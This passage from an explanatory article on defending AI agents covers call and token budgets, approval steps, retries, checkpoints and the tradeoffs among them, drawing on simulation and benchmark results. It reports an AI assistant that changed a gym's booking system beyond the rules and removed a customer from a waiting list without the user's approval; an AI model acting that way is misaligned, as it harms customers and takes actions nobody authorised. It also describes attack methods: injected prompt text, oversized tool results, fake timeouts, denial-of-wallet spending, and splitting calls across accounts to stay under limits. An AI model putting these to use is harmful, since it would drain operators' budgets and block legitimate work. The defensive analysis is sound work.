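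An interruption can also force the agent to obtain permission again. OpenAI recommends credentials that expire quickly and cover a single task, and a pause for new approval when a task goes beyond its original scope. Injected instructions may lead an agent to try to open a new database, but they cannot grant access if a person or a separate policy system must approve the request. The benefit disappears if the software automatically renews the credential whenever the agent requests it.

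Ending a run doesn't cancel the permissions it has already received. Another service may still hold a valid access token, and revoking that token may not stop a job already under way. OpenAI therefore treats stopping the work and revoking permissions as separate operations, and responders need to be able to do both.

A refused request is also useful evidence, because it records which agent or key reached which limit and when. It does not identify the cause, since an unusually hard task can reach the same limit. *AI agent safety and reliability patterns* suggests a soft limit that raises an alert at 50 to 80 per cent of the budget, before the run stops. The alert gives somebody time to save the agent's logs and context.

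### What the tests found

In Forcepoint's September 2026 simulation, a research agent with no call budget or recursion limit made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10, according to SC Media. Another agent, which had a call budget, a recursion limit and a circuit breaker, made one call at $0.02.

Forcepoint chose both the price per call and the 500-call cap at which the first agent stopped, so the 500-fold saving largely reflects those settings. Forcepoint also simulated the tool lookup. The second agent had three controls at once, and the result doesn't show which one stopped it or whether the research assistant had done anything useful when it stopped after one lookup.

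A simulation like this can show that an attack is possible in principle and that a control can interrupt it under the chosen conditions, but not how often the attack happens, what it would cost a real company, or how much legitimate work the control would stop. Forcepoint sells security products, which is a reason to look for independent tests of the same idea.

Chen and colleagues provide a more demanding limit. Before a task begins, their software divides it into sub-tasks and gives each a token budget that it never renews. They calculate the budget from healthy runs. For each training task, they record the most tokens that any sub-task needed. They then take the 95th percentile of these maximums across tasks and add a correction for errors on held-out tasks. If the first prompt would need more tokens than this, they use that amount instead. In either case, they add a 2 per cent margin.

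The software checks the business's own records before unlocking the next sub-task, for example to confirm that an order has changed, instead of relying on the agent's claim to have finished. If the agent runs out of tokens or repeats itself without progress, the software freezes it and may try again with a fresh context built from verified facts. A run gets at most three of these attempts, which draw on a recovery pool that holds 10 per cent of the total token cap and never refills.

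Chen and colleagues tested this on 127 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools to serve simulated customers in areas such as air travel and banking. The comparison agent had the same task plan and the same limits on steps and total time, but no token budgets or recovery, so the experiment measures what those two controls add to the basic limits.

The attacks inserted up to four blocks of text that stayed in the prompt, one oversized tool result, or up to four false timeout errors. The table shows results for Qwen3.8-Flash under the strongest version of each attack.

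| Condition | Tokens per task, comparison | Tokens per task, defended | Tasks solved, comparison | Tasks solved, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 179,400 | 179,800 | 76% | 76% |
| Text that stays in the prompt | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% | 43% |
| Oversized tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | not stated | 3 points lower |
| False timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% | 48% |

The defence worked best against the oversized result, where it cut token use by 77 per cent with little loss of success (three points, or about four tasks). Against text that stayed in the prompt, it cut token use by 23 per cent but solved about 18 fewer tasks. Dividing tokens by the share of tasks solved gives about 480,000 tokens per solved task for the comparison agent and 495,000 for the defended one, so the operator would have paid less overall but slightly more for each solved task.

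The false errors raised the comparison agent's token use by about 22 per cent but cut its success rate from 76 to 43 per cent. An operator who watched only cost would have seen a modest increase and missed the drop in success rate.

The agent needed recovery to solve most of its tasks. Averaged over all strengths of attack, the defended agent solved 58, 64 and 55 per cent of tasks under the three kinds of attack, but only 21, 23 and 31 per cent without recovery. A budget that only ended each run would have limited the bill but still let the attacker prevent most of the work.

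With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the defence again had its largest effect on the oversized result, reducing average use from about 720,000 tokens to 186,000. But at the highest strength of each of the three attacks, the defended agent solved fewer tasks than the comparison agent.

On clean tasks the overhead was small. Total token use rose by 0.2 per cent with Qwen and fell by 1.4 per cent with DeepSeek, though telecom tasks used 9.1 and 4.6 per cent more, respectively. Chen and colleagues measured overhead only in tokens, so these figures leave out waiting time and the work of defining every sub-task beforehand. Defining sub-tasks is realistic for refunds and bookings but much harder for a debugging session, where nobody knows in advance what the steps will be or which record would prove a step complete.

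The attacks did not adapt to the defence. This matters less for a token cap than for a detector, because the cap doesn't depend on recognising an attack. As long as every call passes through the gateway and the gateway counts correctly, an attacker who knows the budget still cannot exceed it, though they can try to make the agent waste all of it.

### Harm that stays within the limit

Some harmful actions need very few calls. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that an AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had approved neither change, and the assistant could not undo the removal. No attacker was involved, but an attacker could do similar harm with as few calls. A rate limit low enough to prevent that would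 also prevent ordinary bookings.

Requiring approval for particular actions, however rarely the agent takes them, is a better control here. A spending limit may not be enough either. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent renews a software subscription because it is about to lapse. The supplier and amount are within the agent's limits, but nobody authorized it to enter into a contract. OpenAI suggests identifying the most serious effect an agent can complete before someone or something else has to make a decision. If that effect is unacceptable, the operator needs to add an approval step before it.

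An attacker with more time can stay just below the limit. Ten calls a minute is 14,400 a day, enough to copy 100,000 customer records one by one in a week. A second limit of 1,000 calls a day would stretch this to 100 days. But if one call can return 1,000 records, copying them all takes only 100 calls and about ten minutes, within both limits. The database should therefore count records or bytes, and total them over weeks as well as minutes.

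Attackers can also divide the work. With k accounts, each with its own bucket, they can make up to

k(B + rT)

calls, or 31,000 an hour with 50 accounts and the earlier settings. Hatagale, who leads AI security at the company SecureLayer7, notes that attackers automate this kind of abuse across many accounts. Unseel describes nested buckets as a way to set limits at several levels. Each call needs a permit from the user's bucket, the organisation's and the whole system's, so 50 accounts in one organisation cannot together exceed its allowance. Forcepoint gives similar advice about money, recommending separate budgets for keys, users and teams, according to TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*.

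Nested limits help less when the accounts appear unrelated, because only the system-wide bucket covers them all, and honest users draw on it too. The operator has to find another link between the accounts, such as a shared payment card, network address or unusual sequence of requests, and apply a joint limit to the group. Any such link can be wrong; employees of one company, for example, may legitimately share a network address.

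### When the limit does the damage

Refusing a call can create more calls, because software often retries after a failure. Suppose a tool's client software tries a failed request four times before giving up, the agent framework runs that whole process up to four times, and the model then asks for the same tool four times. One request can become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Error messages from the failed attempts may also enter the prompt, which makes later model calls more expensive. If a service refuses hundreds of agents at once and they all wait ten seconds before retrying, their retries arrive together and overload it again.

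To prevent this, the operator can allow retries in only one layer. The software should wait longer after each failure and vary the wait randomly so that agents don't all retry at once. A circuit breaker can stop the retries when the service stays down. *AI agent safety and reliability patterns* also recommends bulkheads, which are separate pools of capacity for different tools or tasks. With bulkheads, calls waiting for a failed tool cannot use up the connections that the others need.

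An attacker can also use a budget to shut down the service. Hatagale explains that a denial-of-wallet attack may aim to use up a monthly budget so that the provider slows or cuts off the application. An attacker who can use up $50 an hour of a $3,000 monthly budget would exhaust it in two and a half days, and the service would stay off for the rest of the month.

Dividing the budget by day helps only partly. With $100 a day, the attack would still use up each day's money in two hours, but the money for later days would remain available once the operator had blocked the attacker. Dividing the budget by user works better. If 100 users have $1 a day each, an attacker with one account can spend only $1 a day. Essential agents should also have a reserve that other users cannot draw on, and someone authorized to release more money should be reachable outside office hours.

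Slowing an expensive agent before stopping it is less disruptive than stopping it immediately. SiliconANGLE's *Portal26 launches Agentic Token Controls to cap runaway AI agent spend* (2026) describes a commercial product that throttles agents as they approach a cap and can pause or end those that exceed it. Throttling gives the operator time to respond, but users may notice the slowdown before anyone has decided whether an attack is under way.

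A rate limit can also stop an agent between two connected actions. If an accounting agent has recorded a payment but not the matching invoice, the accounts are left wrong, and if it starts again from the beginning, it may pay twice. Where possible, the operator should make such actions a single transaction, which either completes in full or has no effect. Each payment can also carry a unique identifier so that the payment system ignores repeated requests.

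When this isn't possible, Chen and colleagues use trusted records to decide whether the agent may repeat an action. If the records show that the action did not happen, the agent may try again. If they show that it succeeded, the agent keeps the result and moves on. If they are inconclusive, the software blocks a repeat. Someone may then have to resolve the case by hand, but this is usually better than making a second payment.

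### Limits for agents that run for hours

A legitimate agent can now work for hours, so a run's length is weak evidence that it has gone wrong. The 120-second limit in CodeReport Global's sample code would be reasonable for looking up an order but far too short for a large programming task. Even the 35 minutes that Chen and colleagues allowed would end many long jobs. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push people towards tools with less oversight. For example, an employee might move a blocked job to a personal account, where the company's limits and logs don't apply.

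Checkpoints reduce the cost of an interruption. A checkpoint is a saved record of progress from which the agent can continue, so a stop after four hours need not waste four hours of work. Saving too often also takes time. If each save takes c seconds, interruptions come m seconds apart on average, and the agent saves every x seconds, the share of time lost is about

c/x + x/(2m).

The first term is the time spent saving, and the second is the work lost to interruptions, each of which destroys half an interval of work on average. The total is smallest when x = √(2cm). If a save takes ten seconds and interruptions come every five hours, the agent should save about every ten minutes, and it loses about 3.3 per cent of its time.

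To resume a task, an agent needs the saved conversation and a record of which actions it has completed, which are uncertain, and how much of its budget remains. The record should not contain credentials, because the agent should obtain new ones when it resumes. The remaining budget must carry over, because if each restart came with a new budget, an attacker could get unlimited resources by repeatedly causing interruptions. Chen and colleagues' recovery pool never refills for this reason.

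A checkpoint may also preserve the attack. If the saved conversation contains hidden instructions, the agent will read them again when it resumes. Rebuilding the context from verified facts avoids much of this risk, but it can discard reasoning that the agent needs. The operator should keep the full original conversation separately for investigation and give the resumed agent only the rebuilt context.

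Limits should come from the baseline for each type of task, with some allowance for how many limits a run has to pass. If a run has 20 sub-tasks and each has a limit at the 99th percentile of healthy use, the chance that a healthy run reaches at least one limit is

1 − 0.99²⁰,

or about 18 per cent if the sub-tasks vary independently. At the 99.9th percentile it is 2 per cent. Chen and colleagues deal with this by basing their budget on the most expensive sub-task in each training task.

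A loose limit may be good enough against attacks that multiply costs. A hard cap at five times the usual output would prevent most of the waste from Zhou and colleagues' tool server. Very few healthy runs would reach that cap if they varied as modestly as the repeated runs Smékal measured. For coding agents as unpredictable as those Bai and colleagues tested, pausing the run with the option to continue is safer than ending it automatically.

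When a rate limit pauses an agent, someone has to decide whether it can continue. A run that stops at two in the morning may wait seven hours for that decision, which is longer than the task might have taken. If the agent can only read files and edit an isolated copy of the code, the operator could approve one small extension of the limit in advance. An agent that can make payments or change customer records should wait for someone to decide.
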